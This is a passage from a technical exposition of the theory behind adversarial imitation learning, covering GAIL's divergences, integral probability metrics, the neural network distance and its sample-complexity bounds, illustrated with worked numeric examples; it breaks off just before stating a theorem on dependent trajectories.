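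*Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) notes that the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is a metric. Ho and Ermon describe GAIL as minimising "a true metric" between occupancy measures, but it minimises the divergence itself, which violates the triangle inequality. If one policy always goes left, another always goes right, and a third tosses a coin, the divergence between the first two is 0.693, but each is only 0.216 from the third. The path through the third policy therefore totals 0.432, which is less than the direct distance. This doesn't affect training, because minimising the divergence also minimises its square root.

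### Other losses and other divergences

The Jensen–Shannon divergence belongs to a large family. Let u = ρ_E/ρ_π be the ratio of the two frequencies at a pair, and let f be a convex function with f(1) = 0. The corresponding f-divergence is

D_f = Σ ρ_π f(u).

This formula is of little direct use to a learner that has samples but doesn't know the ratio. The way round the problem is to describe f by its tangent lines. A convex function is the highest of all its tangents at every point, so

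f(u) = max over t of { tu − f*(t) },

where f* is the convex conjugate, the same construction that turned GAIL's regulariser into a distance. Multiplying by ρ_π and summing over the pairs, with a separate t = T(s, a) for each, gives the variational form:

D_f = max over T of { Σ ρ_E T − Σ ρ_π f*(T) }.

This form no longer contains the ratio, only an average over the expert's pairs and an average over the learner's, and samples can estimate both. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) used it to turn any f-divergence into an adversarial training objective. The best T at each pair is f′(u), the slope of f at the ratio u. GAIL's objective is the case T = log D, for which −f*(T) is log(1 − D).

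| Divergence | f(u) | Best T | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Kullback–Leibler | u log u | 1 + log u | 0.347 |
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler | −log u | −1/u | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[u log u − (1 + u) log((1 + u)/2)] | ½ log(2u/(1 + u)) | 0.108 |
| Total variation | ½\|u − 1\| | ½ where u > 1, −½ where u < 1 | 0.25 |

The forward Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(ρ_E/ρ_π) over the expert's visits. The reverse divergence is the average of log(ρ_π/ρ_E) over the learner's visits. It is infinite if the learner ever visits pair 3, because the expert never does.

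Any function other than the best T gives too low a value. For the forward divergence, the best T takes the values 1, 1.69 and minus infinity. Replacing these with the rougher guess 1, 1.5 and 0 lowers the result from 0.347 to 0.246. The variational form therefore gives a lower bound on the divergence, and how tight the bound is depends on how close the search over functions gets to the best T.

### Integral probability metrics

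A second family of distances dispenses with the ratio altogether. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, define an integral probability metric by choosing a class F of functions and taking the largest difference in mean that any of them shows:

d_F = max over f in F of | Σ ρ_E f − Σ ρ_π f |.

If we treat each function f in the class as a reward, this distance is the largest gap in mean reward per step between the expert and the learner. Abbeel and Ng's distance between feature expectations has the same form, up to a factor that depends on the horizon, and its class consists of weighted sums of features.

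Allowing every function with values between 0 and 1 gives the total variation distance. The best function is 1 on pairs the expert visits more often than the learner and 0 elsewhere, so the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in how often they visit each pair, or 0.25 in the example. Someone guessing which policy produced a sampled pair would be right at most 62.5 per cent of the time. Sriperumbudur and colleagues let the functions range from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance, so their total variation for the example would be 0.5.

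The Wasserstein distance also requires a distance between state-action pairs. Its class contains the functions that change by at most 1 per unit of that distance, called 1-Lipschitz functions. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, the Wasserstein distance equals the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the probability moved times the distance it travels. Turning the learner's distribution into the expert's requires moving 0.25 of probability from pair 3 to pair 2. If those pairs have nearly the same steering angle and are 0.1 apart, the Wasserstein distance is 0.025, and if they are 10 apart, it is 2.5. Total variation is 0.25 and Jensen–Shannon is 0.108 in both cases.

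Sriperumbudur and colleagues show how the families are related by writing both as

max over f in F of { Σ ρ_E f − Σ ρ_π φ*(f) }.

Both f-divergences and integral probability metrics measure the distance between two distributions P and Q by maximising E_P[f] − E_Q[φ*(f)] over discriminators f. An f-divergence allows any function as the discriminator, and the choice of φ* determines the divergence. An integral probability metric fixes φ*(f) = f and restricts the discriminator to a class F, which determines the metric. Total variation is provably the only distance in both families, apart from the trivial one that is zero for equal distributions and infinite for all others.

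### When the policies have no pair in common

Suppose actions are continuous, and the expert always steers at an angle of 0.10 while the learner always steers at 0.11. The two policies never produce the same state-action pair, so the ratio u is infinite on the expert's pairs and zero on the learner's. Each f-divergence then has a fixed value, however close or far apart the two angles are. That value is f(0) plus the limit of f(u)/u as u goes to infinity, which is log 2 for Jensen–Shannon, 1 for total variation and infinity for both Kullback–Leibler divergences.

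*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates this with two parallel vertical lines a distance θ apart, each carrying a uniform distribution. The Wasserstein distance between them is θ, so it shrinks smoothly to zero as the lines approach each other. The other distances stay fixed until the lines coincide, then drop to zero. Total variation does this too, even though it is an integral probability metric like the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance avoids the sudden drop because the functions that define it cannot change abruptly between neighbouring points.

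In GAIL, a perfect discriminator outputs 0 at every pair the learner visits, so the reward −log(1 − D) is zero at all of them, and steering at 0.11 gets the same reward as steering at 0.50. The best function for the Wasserstein distance falls steadily as the angle moves away from the expert's, so a smaller error gets a higher reward. Practical policies usually add random noise to their actions, which makes some overlap with the expert likely and the contrast weaker. But a narrow policy far from the expert's actions still has almost no overlap.

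### Covering the expert's behaviour or concentrating on part of it

The f-divergences in the table are all zero when the learner matches the expert and positive otherwise, so they all have the same minimum if an exact match is possible. The choice between them affects the final policy only when the learner cannot represent the expert's behaviour, or when training ends before reaching the minimum.

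Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of several, using different divergences. The best fit had a standard deviation of 1.83 under the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, 1.75 under Jensen–Shannon and 1.63 under the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. Minimising the forward divergence tends to give a wide model that covers all the data, because the divergence is infinite if the model gives no probability to something the data contain. The reverse divergence is infinite if the model produces something the data never contain, so minimising it tends to give a narrow model that stays where the data are dense.

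In imitation, the difference can determine whether a car crashes. If drivers pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, a policy that can only output one steering angle plus noise will cover both by aiming between them. Ke and colleagues argue that a learner should instead settle on one side, and should therefore minimise the reverse divergence. They illustrate this with a one-state problem in which the expert picks actions a and b with equal probability and never picks c. The learner can always take a, always take b, or follow a mixed policy that sometimes takes c. If the mixed policy takes c one time in five and splits the rest evenly between a and b, the distances from the expert are as follows.

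| Distance from the expert | Always a | Mixed (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward Kullback–Leibler | infinite | 0.22 |
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler | 0.69 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Only the reverse divergence always selects the policy that never takes c. Jensen–Shannon, GAIL's divergence, selects the mixed policy when it takes c less than half the time, and "always a" when it takes c more often than that. This fits Ke and colleagues' remark that Jensen–Shannon can favour either kind of policy, depending on the task and on where training starts. They found the same pattern on a grid of nine squares with an undesirable square in the middle. The policy with the smallest reverse divergence followed one of the expert's two routes, while forward Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon both selected a policy in between.

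Whether the reverse divergence is safer depends on what c represents. If c is a collision, one time in five is a disaster. If c is a harmless detour, a learner that has dropped half of the expert's behaviours may be a worse imitator than one that sometimes takes the detour.

Ke and colleagues' larger experiments leave the question open. On six MuJoCo tasks, the reverse divergence scored higher than GAIL's on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah and about the same on the rest. But the experts were trained with reinforcement learning and each had a single way of moving, so there were no competing modes to choose between. Training was also slow and got stuck until they mixed in the true reward with a weight of 0.2. A real imitation learner would not have that reward.

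### Direction of the divergence or matching of states?

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, asked why adversarial imitation does much better than cloning with few demonstrations, even though both recover the expert exactly at their ideal optimum. One possible reason is that adversarial methods match the states the expert visits as well as its actions. Another is the direction of the divergence. Cloning minimises a forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, while AIRL, a relative of GAIL with a different reward, minimises the reverse divergence between occupancy measures.

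To separate these explanations, they built FAIRL, a version of AIRL meant to minimise the forward divergence between occupancy measures. If FAIRL also beat cloning, the direction of the divergence could not be the main cause. They trained experts on four MuJoCo tasks, recorded 4, 16 or 32 trajectories and kept every twentieth step. The scores below are averages over three training runs, with each policy taking its most probable action.

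| Task | Cloning, 4 | AIRL, 4 | FAIRL, 4 | Cloning, 32 | AIRL, 32 | FAIRL, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 | 872 | 8,347 | 8,302 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 | 147 | 5,984 | 6,365 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 | 726 | 4,433 | 4,807 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 | 2,253 | 3,425 | 3,428 |

FAIRL outperformed behavioural cloning in every setting and scored slightly above AIRL in most. Ghasemipour and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that matching the expert's states accounts for most of the advantage over cloning. They leave open whether the reverse divergence is better, because either method could score higher with enough tuning. A proper test would also need experts whose behaviour has several modes.

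"Conclusive" is too strong, partly because of how FAIRL works. The three-pair example shows the difficulty. Here are the rewards that an ideal discriminator produces.

| Method | Reward | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −log(1 − D) | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0 |
| GAIL, variant reward | log D | −0.69 | −0.41 | −∞ |
| AIRL | log D − log(1 − D) | 0 | 0.69 | −∞ |
| FAIRL | −u log u | 0 | −1.39 | 0 |

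GAIL and AIRL both give the highest reward to pair 2, which the learner neglects, while FAIRL gives it the lowest. FAIRL's reward averages −0.347 over the learner's visits, which is exactly the negative of the forward divergence, and the method is based on this equality. But a policy step treats the reward as fixed, so a step on these rewards would make the learner visit pair 2 even less and increase the forward divergence. Ghasemipour and colleagues rejected the simpler reward u, arguing that it gives no training signal because its average is always 1. In the example, though, u is 1, 2 and 0 for the three pairs, so it is highest for the neglected one. FAIRL trained well in practice, with limits on the discriminator's output and a tuned penalty on its gradients, but it is unclear how far its scores reflect the forward divergence.

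The same experiments provide better evidence for matching states. In DAgger, the method of Ross and colleagues, the expert labels the states that the learner reaches. DAgger uses the same loss as cloning, with the divergence in the same direction, and changes only the states. It scored 8,418 on HalfCheetah and 6,978 on Ant. But it also received far more expert labels than cloning, so this comparison is confounded too. No version of the experiment separates the effect of matching states from that of access to the environment, because a learner can't match states without visiting them.

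Ghasemipour and colleagues plot GAIL's reward as log D, the variant in the table, and conclude that GAIL only discourages visits beyond the expert's. That conclusion depends on this choice of reward. The original reward, −log(1 − D), has the opposite shape, nearly flat where the learner goes too often and rising where it goes too rarely.

Later papers argue for the reverse divergence more often than they test it. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) adopts it because averaging over modes can be dangerous, and cites Ghasemipour and colleagues among those who favour it, although Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments left the matter undecided. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) cites Ke and colleagues' argument and adds that the reverse divergence compares actions on the learner's own states, which is where cloning drifts.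 *f-GAIL* (2020) agrees that the choice affects the learned policy, but treats the best divergence as varying by task and learns f along with the policy. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) makes the most careful case, arguing that the reverse divergence suits a designer who wants to imitate some aspects of the demonstrations perfectly and discard others.

### Ideal divergences and real discriminators

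Every identity above assumes that the discriminator can take any value at any state-action pair and has reached its optimum, but neither assumption holds in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that fully training the discriminator after every generator update would take too much computation, and that on a finite dataset it would overfit. They took one discriminator step per generator step instead.

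A discriminator that has not finished training underestimates the divergence. If D has only reached 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 in the example, the logistic loss implies a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.060 instead of 0.108. If D is still one half everywhere, the estimate is zero. The estimate can even be negative, which a true divergence cannot be, if the discriminator is wrong about which policy favours which pair.

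More training does not help a discriminator that lacks the capacity to represent the difference between two policies. Suppose its output can depend only on whether a pair is pair 1. Both policies spend half their time there, so the best it can do is output one half everywhere. The divergence implied by the logistic loss is then zero, and so is the corresponding integral probability metric. The learner gets a constant reward of log 2, so changing its policy would not increase its return. The same would be true of a learner with frequencies (0.5, 0, 0.5), whose total variation distance from the expert is 0.5.

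Neural networks are much richer than that, but they are still a restricted class. Xu and colleagues therefore treat GAIL as minimising a distance defined by its networks rather than the ideal f-divergence. They treat Wasserstein versions the same way, because no network class of fixed size contains every 1-Lipschitz function. The original Wasserstein method kept its functions from changing too fast by clipping each network weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, which Arjovsky and colleagues themselves called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. The result approximates the Wasserstein distance only up to an unknown scale, and only as closely as the network allows.

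These departures from the ideal are not always harmful. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) reports that generative adversarial networks can learn distributions in cases where the divergence account predicts failure. A smooth, partly trained discriminator may still have a gradient pointing towards the expert's data where a perfect discriminator would be flat.

If the averages are exact, a measured distance above zero proves that the two policies differ, but a distance of zero doesn't prove they are the same, since the discriminator may have missed a difference. If the averages come from a finite set of demonstrations, even a distance above zero may not reflect a real difference, because a flexible discriminator can find differences that exist only in the sample.

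## The neural network distance and why it can be estimated from samples

The learner has only n recorded state-action pairs from the expert, so training replaces the expert's occupancy measure ρ_E with their empirical distribution, which gives each pair a probability of 1/n. Making the measured distance small is useful only if it is close to the true distance. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, showed that in high dimensions this condition fails for the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance, but holds for a weaker distance built from networks of limited size. Their theorems, written for image generators, also apply to state-action pairs written as vectors, except that the theorems assume independent samples and successive pairs in a demonstration are not independent.

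### Two samples from the same Gaussian

Suppose two separate samples of n points each come from the same d-dimensional Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/d. A typical point then has length close to 1. Because both samples come from one distribution, the true distance is zero under any definition. Arora and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − n²e^(−cd) for some positive constant c, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two samples is log 2 and the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1.

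Two samples of n points from a continuous distribution have no point in common, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their empirical distributions is log 2, its maximum, however large n is. Blurring the samples with a little Gaussian noise hardly helps. If the noise has variance σ²/d in each of the d coordinates and σ is below a small constant divided by √(log n), the divergence still exceeds log 2 − 1/n.

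The Wasserstein result holds because random points are far apart in high dimensions. The difference between two independent draws has variance 2/d in each coordinate, so the distance between them is close to √2 (about 1.41), and much closer pairs are extremely rare. In 1,000 dimensions, a standard tail bound shows that the chance of two given points being within 1.1 of each other is below e^(−53). Each sample would need hundreds of billions of points before one such pair became likely. Without such pairs, turning one sample into the other means moving all the probability by more than 1.1.

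This makes the measured distance a poor guide for training. A learner that matched the expert perfectly would have a large measured distance, while one that memorised the n recorded points would have a measured distance of zero and a true distance of at least 1.1. Even a learner that always produced the origin would have a smaller measured distance than the true distribution, because the origin is about 1 away from each recorded point.

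*Nonparametric Density Estimation under Adversarial Losses* (2018) uses a lower bound to argue that a better estimator is unlikely to avoid this problem without much stronger assumptions. One such assumption is that the data occupy only a small part of the space. *On the Statistical Properties of Generative Adversarial Models* (2024) proves an error of order n^(−β/s), where β measures the smoothness of the test functions and s is any number above the data's intrinsic dimension. With β = 1, halving the error requires 2ˢ times as much data. That factor is 32 for s = 5 but about 10¹¹⁸ for s = 393, the number of coordinates in a state-action pair of the Humanoid task. A simulated walker that repeats one gait probably stays near a set of much lower dimension, so the Gaussian example is close to a worst case for imitation.

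### A distance limited to networks

The way out is to ask for less. Let F be the set of functions that a network of fixed architecture can compute as its p weights range over a bounded set, with outputs D(s, a) between 0 and 1. The neural network distance is

d_F(ρ_E, ρ_π) = max over D in F of | Σ ρ_E D − Σ ρ_π D |.

This is an integral probability metric with networks as its function class. Arora and colleagues extend it to other training losses with a concave function φ:

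d_F,φ(ρ_E, ρ_π) = max over D in F of { Σ ρ_E φ(D) + Σ ρ_π φ(1 − D) } − 2φ(1/2).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that subtracting 2φ(1/2) assigns a value of zero to a discriminator that outputs one half everywhere. If F contains 1 − D whenever it contains D, then φ(t) = t recovers the neural network distance. Choosing φ(t) = log t gives GAIL's objective plus a constant. Because log t is unbounded below as t approaches zero, the theory uses a bounded version such as log(δ + (1 − δ)t) with a small positive δ.

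The main theorem needs two conditions. The values of φ lie between −Δ and Δ, and its slope is at most L_φ. Moving the weights by a distance r changes the network's output by at most Lr. There is then a constant c such that, with

n ≥ c p Δ² log(L L_φ p/ε)/ε²

samples from each distribution, the measured and true distances differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − e^(−p). The number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, and halving ε takes slightly more than four times as many. The dimension of the data matters only because a network with more inputs has more weights. L can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but only its logarithm enters the formula.

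### The covering argument

The mean output of a discriminator fixed in advance is easy to estimate from samples. If its outputs lie between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the sample mean misses the true mean by more than 0.1 with probability at most 2e^(−0.02n), so 265 samples bring the risk below 1 per cent. But training uses the data to select the discriminator that shows the largest difference, so the guarantee must hold at once for all of the infinitely many discriminators in the class.

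A covering number lets us treat the class as finite. It is the smallest number of points needed to put everything in a set within a chosen radius of at least one of them. For the interval from 0 to 1 and a radius of 0.1, the covering number is 5, since the points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are enough. For the unit square, with distance measured by the larger of the two coordinate differences, it is 25. For p weights between 0 and 1, it is 5ᵖ.

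By the union bound, the chance that at least one representative network has a bad sample mean is at most the sum of their separate chances. With 5ᵖ representatives, the sum is 5ᵖ × 2e^(−0.02n). Because each network's chance of failure shrinks exponentially with n, a sample size proportional to p is enough to keep the sum small, even though the number of networks grows exponentially with p.

| Weights | Representative networks | Samples for all means to be within 0.1, with 99 per cent confidence |
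|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 1 | 265 |
| 2 | 25 | 426 |
| 100 | about 10⁷⁰ | 8,312 |

The union bound keeps each representative's sample mean within ε/4 of its true mean. To extend this to the other networks, Arora and colleagues take a radius of ε/(8 L L_φ), so that moving from any network to its nearest representative changes φ(D) by at most ε/8 at every point. The true mean and the sample mean therefore each change by at most ε/8, and any network's error is at most ε/4 + ε/8 + ε/8 = ε/2. The learner's data contribute another ε/2, which gives the ε in the theorem.

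The part of the argument about the expert's data does not depend on the learner's policy. The same demonstrations can therefore be reused for every training update without losing the guarantee, provided that the learner collects fresh samples for each new policy and makes at most eᵖ updates.

The number of samples the theorem requires grows with the number of weights, p, so it is large for realistic networks. A discriminator with 393 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units has 49,601 weights. For ε = 0.1, p/ε² is about 5 million, before the constant and the logarithm. GAIL's largest Humanoid dataset had about 12,000 pairs, so this theorem cannot explain why GAIL worked on that task.

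### What a limited discriminator misses

The same theorem implies that two distributions can be far apart even when their neural network distance is small. If n is as large as the theorem requires, the empirical distribution of n expert samples is within neural network distance ε of the expert's distribution. A distribution supported on about p/ε² points, up to a logarithmic factor, can therefore be indistinguishable from the expert's, to within ε, by any discriminator with p weights. This holds even when the expert's distribution is continuous and the total variation distance between the two is 1. Giving the discriminator more expert data does not help, because the limit comes from its capacity.

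A small distance therefore does not prove that a learner has acquired the expert's full range of behaviour. An expert driver might join a roundabout in thousands of slightly different ways, depending on the traffic. A learner that reproduced only a few hundred of them, in suitable proportions, might be nearly indistinguishable from the expert to every discriminator of moderate size. If the true reward is one of those discriminators, the omission lowers the mean reward per step by at most the distance, which is small. If the reward depends on something the networks cannot compute, the distance gives no such guarantee.

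The environment makes the extreme case harder to reach in imitation than in image generation. A generator can output any list of images, but a finite list of state-action pairs is usually not the occupancy measure of any policy, because it violates the conservation of probability mass. Random starts and transitions carry the learner into new states whatever it has memorised. Rare behaviour can still disappear, because it contributes little to the distance. If emergency braking takes up one step in a thousand, leaving it out while keeping the rest of the behaviour the same changes the mean of any function between 0 and 1 by at most about 0.001. The distance would therefore be tiny even with an unlimited discriminator.

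Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested whether real image generators lose diversity in this way. They used the birthday paradox, which implies that if a generator chooses evenly among N images, a batch of about √N will probably contain a duplicate. They picked out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch with an automatic measure, then inspected them by eye. Batches of about 400 faces from DCGAN, a standard image generator, contained near-duplicates at least half the time. This suggests that the generator could produce roughly 400², or 160,000, distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 or more photographs in the training set. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training photograph, so the generator had not simply memorised its data. As the corollary would predict, diversity grew almost linearly with the size of the discriminator before levelling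 off.

The experiment supports the theory but does not establish the cause. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, suspect incomplete training, because a well-trained discriminator can often still tell generated images from real ones. They also show that a limited class of discriminators can be strong enough if the class of generators is limited too. For Gaussians with bounded means and well-behaved covariances, single-neuron discriminators give a distance that is at most the Wasserstein distance W and at least a constant times W/√d. This distance is easy to estimate, unlike W. The result offers some hope for imitation, where the environment restricts the possible occupancy measures, but a designer would still have to find discriminators suited to that environment.

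A larger discriminator does not always help. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a certain kind of pseudorandom generator exists, a simple function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. From this assumption, the paper constructs small networks whose output stays a constant Wasserstein distance from the target, although no discriminator of polynomial size and bounded steepness can detect the difference, even with unlimited data. The result shows that such networks can exist, but gives no reason to think that ordinary training would find one.

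### Rademacher complexity

Counting weights is a crude way to measure a class, because networks with many weights may still compute only tame functions. Rademacher complexity measures what the functions can do on a sample. Give each of n points x₁, …, xₙ a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the function in the class that agrees best with the signs. The Rademacher complexity is the average agreement,

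R_n(F) = expected value of max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ).

With two points there are four equally likely sign patterns. If the class contains only the constant functions +1 and −1, the best agreement is 1 when the signs are equal and 0 when they differ, so the complexity is 1/2. If the class contains every function with values ±1, some function always matches both signs and the complexity is 1. With 100 points, the complexity of the constant class falls to about 0.08, while that of the class of all functions stays at 1.

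We can relate R_n(F) to estimation error by introducing a second sample of n points from the same distribution. The mean of f over this sample can replace its true mean, so the estimation error becomes an average of differences f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ). Swapping xᵢ and xᵢ′ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we can give each difference a random sign. Splitting the sum into its xᵢ′ and xᵢ terms then gives R_n(F) twice. Therefore, if F contains −f whenever it contains f, the largest gap between true mean and sample mean over all f in F is at most 2R_n(F) on average.

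For linear functions w · x with weights of length at most ω and inputs of length at most B, the complexity is at most ωB/√n, regardless of the dimension of x. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that a bound based on this complexity is uninformative if the class can fit random signs perfectly. Total variation is hard to estimate for the same reason, because its class contains every function with values between 0 and 1 and can separate any two samples that have no point in common.

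Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs*, used Rademacher complexity to bound the error of the trained generator. In terms of imitation, let ρ̂_E be the empirical distribution of the demonstrations, ρ̂ the occupancy measure that training selects and ρ* the best one available to the learner. Applying the triangle inequality twice gives

d_F(ρ_E, ρ̂) ≤ d_F(ρ_E, ρ*) + 2 d_F(ρ_E, ρ̂_E) + ε,

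where ε is the amount by which training misses its own minimum. If the discriminators' outputs are at most Δ in size, then with probability at least 1 − δ the middle term is at most

4R_n(F) + 2Δ√(2 log(1/δ)/n).

This error does not depend on the size of the policy class. A richer policy class can only reduce the first term, so in this setting a very flexible policy does not overfit the demonstrations as long as the discriminators are simple. The result assumes that the learner's own distribution is known exactly, and its measure of success uses the same discriminators as training.

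### When a distance of zero means equality

With a small discriminator class F, the distance is easy to estimate from samples but may miss differences between distributions. Zhang and colleagues show that a distance of zero guarantees that two distributions are equal if weighted sums of discriminators in F, plus a constant, can approximate every bounded continuous function as closely as desired, that is, if the linear span of F and the constant functions is dense in the bounded continuous functions. When the data lie in a closed and bounded region, this condition is also necessary.

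If every discriminator has the same mean under two distributions, so does every weighted sum of discriminators. If those sums can approximate every bounded continuous function, then every such function also has the same mean under both distributions, so the distributions are identical.

In the example with three state-action pairs, a function is a list of three numbers. A discriminator that is nonzero only on pair 1 fails the condition on its own, because its multiples plus a constant give only lists of the form (a, b, b). If we add a discriminator that is nonzero only on pair 2, weighted sums of the two plus a constant give every list, so no single discriminator has to be the ideal one.

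Even a class of single neurons, σ(w · x + b), satisfies the condition on a closed and bounded region if the activation function σ is continuous and not a polynomial, because weighted sums of single neurons are networks with one hidden layer. For the ReLU activation, max(0, z), w and b can also stay within a fixed bound. Multiplying both by ten only multiplies the neuron's output by ten, and the coefficients of the weighted sum can provide the same factor.

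The span of sigmoid or tanh neurons is still dense when their weights are bounded, although Zhang and colleagues claim otherwise. Differences between neurons with almost equal weights approximate derivatives of the activation function, and combining these derivatives gives every polynomial. In practice, the disadvantage is that the sums may need enormous coefficients.

The density condition concerns only a distance of exactly zero, so it is consistent with the finding that a short list of points can fool every discriminator. Two distributions at a distance of 0.01 can still differ greatly. Zhang and colleagues quantify this by comparing their single-neuron distance, d_F, with the stronger bounded Lipschitz distance, whose functions have values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1. For ReLU neurons in d dimensions, the bounded Lipschitz distance is at most of order d_F^(2/(d+3)), up to logarithms.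 Ignoring constants, a d_F of 0.001 limits the bounded Lipschitz distance to about 0.1 in 3 dimensions but only to about 0.5 in 17. Larger networks with the same bounds on their weights give a stronger distance than single neurons do, because fewer of them have to be combined to reproduce a given function.

Some loss of strength is unavoidable. *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) proves that networks with bounded weights cannot approximate all 1-Lipschitz functions well in high dimensions. The proof is by contradiction. If the networks could do so, their distance would be as hard to estimate as the Wasserstein distance, but their Rademacher complexity shows that it is not. In d dimensions, halving the resulting lower bound on the approximation error requires a weight limit 2^((d−2)/2) times as large, which is 512 times as large when d = 20.

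The worst cases tend to involve irregular distributions, such as finite lists of points. For smooth densities, *Density estimation using the perceptron* (2023) shows that minimising a weak distance of this kind can still bring the total variation error close to the best achievable rate.

### How accurate any estimate can be

The covering argument gives an error of order 1/√n, but it doesn't show whether a better method could beat that rate or whether the number of weights matters. Ji and Liang (2018), in *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance*, answered both questions for networks in which each layer's weight matrix has a limited Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Let M be the product of these limits over all k layers, B the largest length of an input vector, and n and m the numbers of samples from the expert and the learner.

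With ReLU activations, the measured distance differs from the true one by at most

√2 BM (2√(k log 2) + √(log(1/δ)) + √2)(1/√n + 1/√m)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Conversely, whatever method is used, some pair of distributions makes its error at least

0.17 BM × max(1/√n, 1/√m)

with probability at least 1/4. For inputs of unlimited length whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, a similar lower bound holds with 0.08 in place of 0.17.

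The lower bound comes from comparing two cases that cannot be reliably distinguished using a sample. In the first, the two distributions are identical and their distance is zero. In the second, they differ by order 1/√n and their distance is positive. Any method that gives nearly the same answer in both cases must be wrong in at least one.

The two bounds scale in the same way with the sample size and the product BM, but differently with depth, since only the upper bound contains √k. For three layers, B = M = 1, 10,000 samples from each side and 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound is 0.17 and the lower bound is 0.0017. The distance cannot exceed 2, so the upper bound is still informative. It is also the same for a network with 49,601 weights as for one with 50, because it depends on the size of the weights rather than their number. Multiplying every layer of a three-layer network by 10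 multiplies both the error bound and the distance itself by 1,000, so an error can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the discriminators.

A different bound on Rademacher complexity removes the factor √k, but the error bound then shrinks as 1/n^(1/4) instead of 1/√n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this error bound is smaller only when the number of layers, k, exceeds √n, which is 100 for 10,000 samples. *Parallelly Tempered Generative Adversarial Nets* (2024) applied the same style of analysis to a new training method, and its bound still contains √k.

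Later work turned from estimating the distance to assessing the quality of the trained generator. Ji, Zhou and Liang (2021), in *Understanding Estimation and Generalization Error of Generative Adversarial Networks*, drop the assumption that the generator's distribution is known exactly and let training use only m samples from it. The generator's complexity then enters the error bound, multiplied by the discriminator's, so balancing the two sources of error generally takes more generated samples than real ones. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error below 0.015 BM/√n, which again leaves a gap of √k. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) measures the error with a fixed class of smooth test functions instead of the training discriminators. It splits the total error into two statistical errors from finite samples and two approximation errors, one for what the generator cannot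 produce and one for what the discriminator cannot detect.

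## How many demonstrations are needed to estimate the distance

The sample sizes in the previous section assume independent draws, but in a demonstration each state depends on the one before. A car in the left lane now will almost certainly be there a tenth of a second later, so the second observation adds little to the first. The learner's occupancy measure is also difficult to estimate because it changes with every policy update, and the learner can only sample the new one by running the new policy in the environment.

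Two papers from 2020 adapt the theory to imitation. Chen and colleagues allow state-action pairs within a demonstration to depend on each other, and derive how much this weakens the guarantee. Xu and colleagues assume the pairs are independent, but account for the sampling error in the learner's own data.

### How quickly a recording forgets its past

Imagine a recording in which only the car's lane varies. There are two lanes, and the car changes lane with probability 0.05 at each step, so in the long run it spends half its time in each. The correlation between the lane now and the lane k steps later is 0.9ᵏ. For estimating the share of time in the left lane, 10,000 consecutive steps are worth about

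10,000 × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9) = 526

independent observations. The typical error of the estimate is 0.022, whereas 10,000 independent observations would give 0.005.

The β-mixing coefficient is a standard measure of such dependence. A Markov process is stationary if its distribution over states stays the same over time. For such a process, *Contrastive learning of strong-mixing continuous-time stochastic processes* (2021) defines the coefficient β(k) as the total variation distance between the state distribution after time k, given the starting point, and the long-run distribution, averaged over starting points. In the lane example, β(k) = ½ × 0.9ᵏ, which is 0.45 after one step and below 0.003 after fifty.

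Chen and colleagues assume that the expert's state-action pairs form a stationary process with

β(k) ≤ β₀ exp(−β₁kᵅ)

for some positive constants β₀, β₁ and α. In the lane example these are 0.5, 0.105 and 1. Stationarity is an idealisation, since a robot that starts from standing and speeds up is not in its long-run distribution during the first steps.

### The bound for dependent trajectories

Chen and colleagues use an integral probability metric, d_R, which compares long-run average rewards per step over a class R of reward functions. If R contains r, it also contains −r, and every reward in R has absolute value at most B_r.

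Suppose the learner has n demonstrations of T steps each, and training finds a policy π̂ whose measured distance is within ε of the smallest that any available policy could reach. Theorem 1 then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

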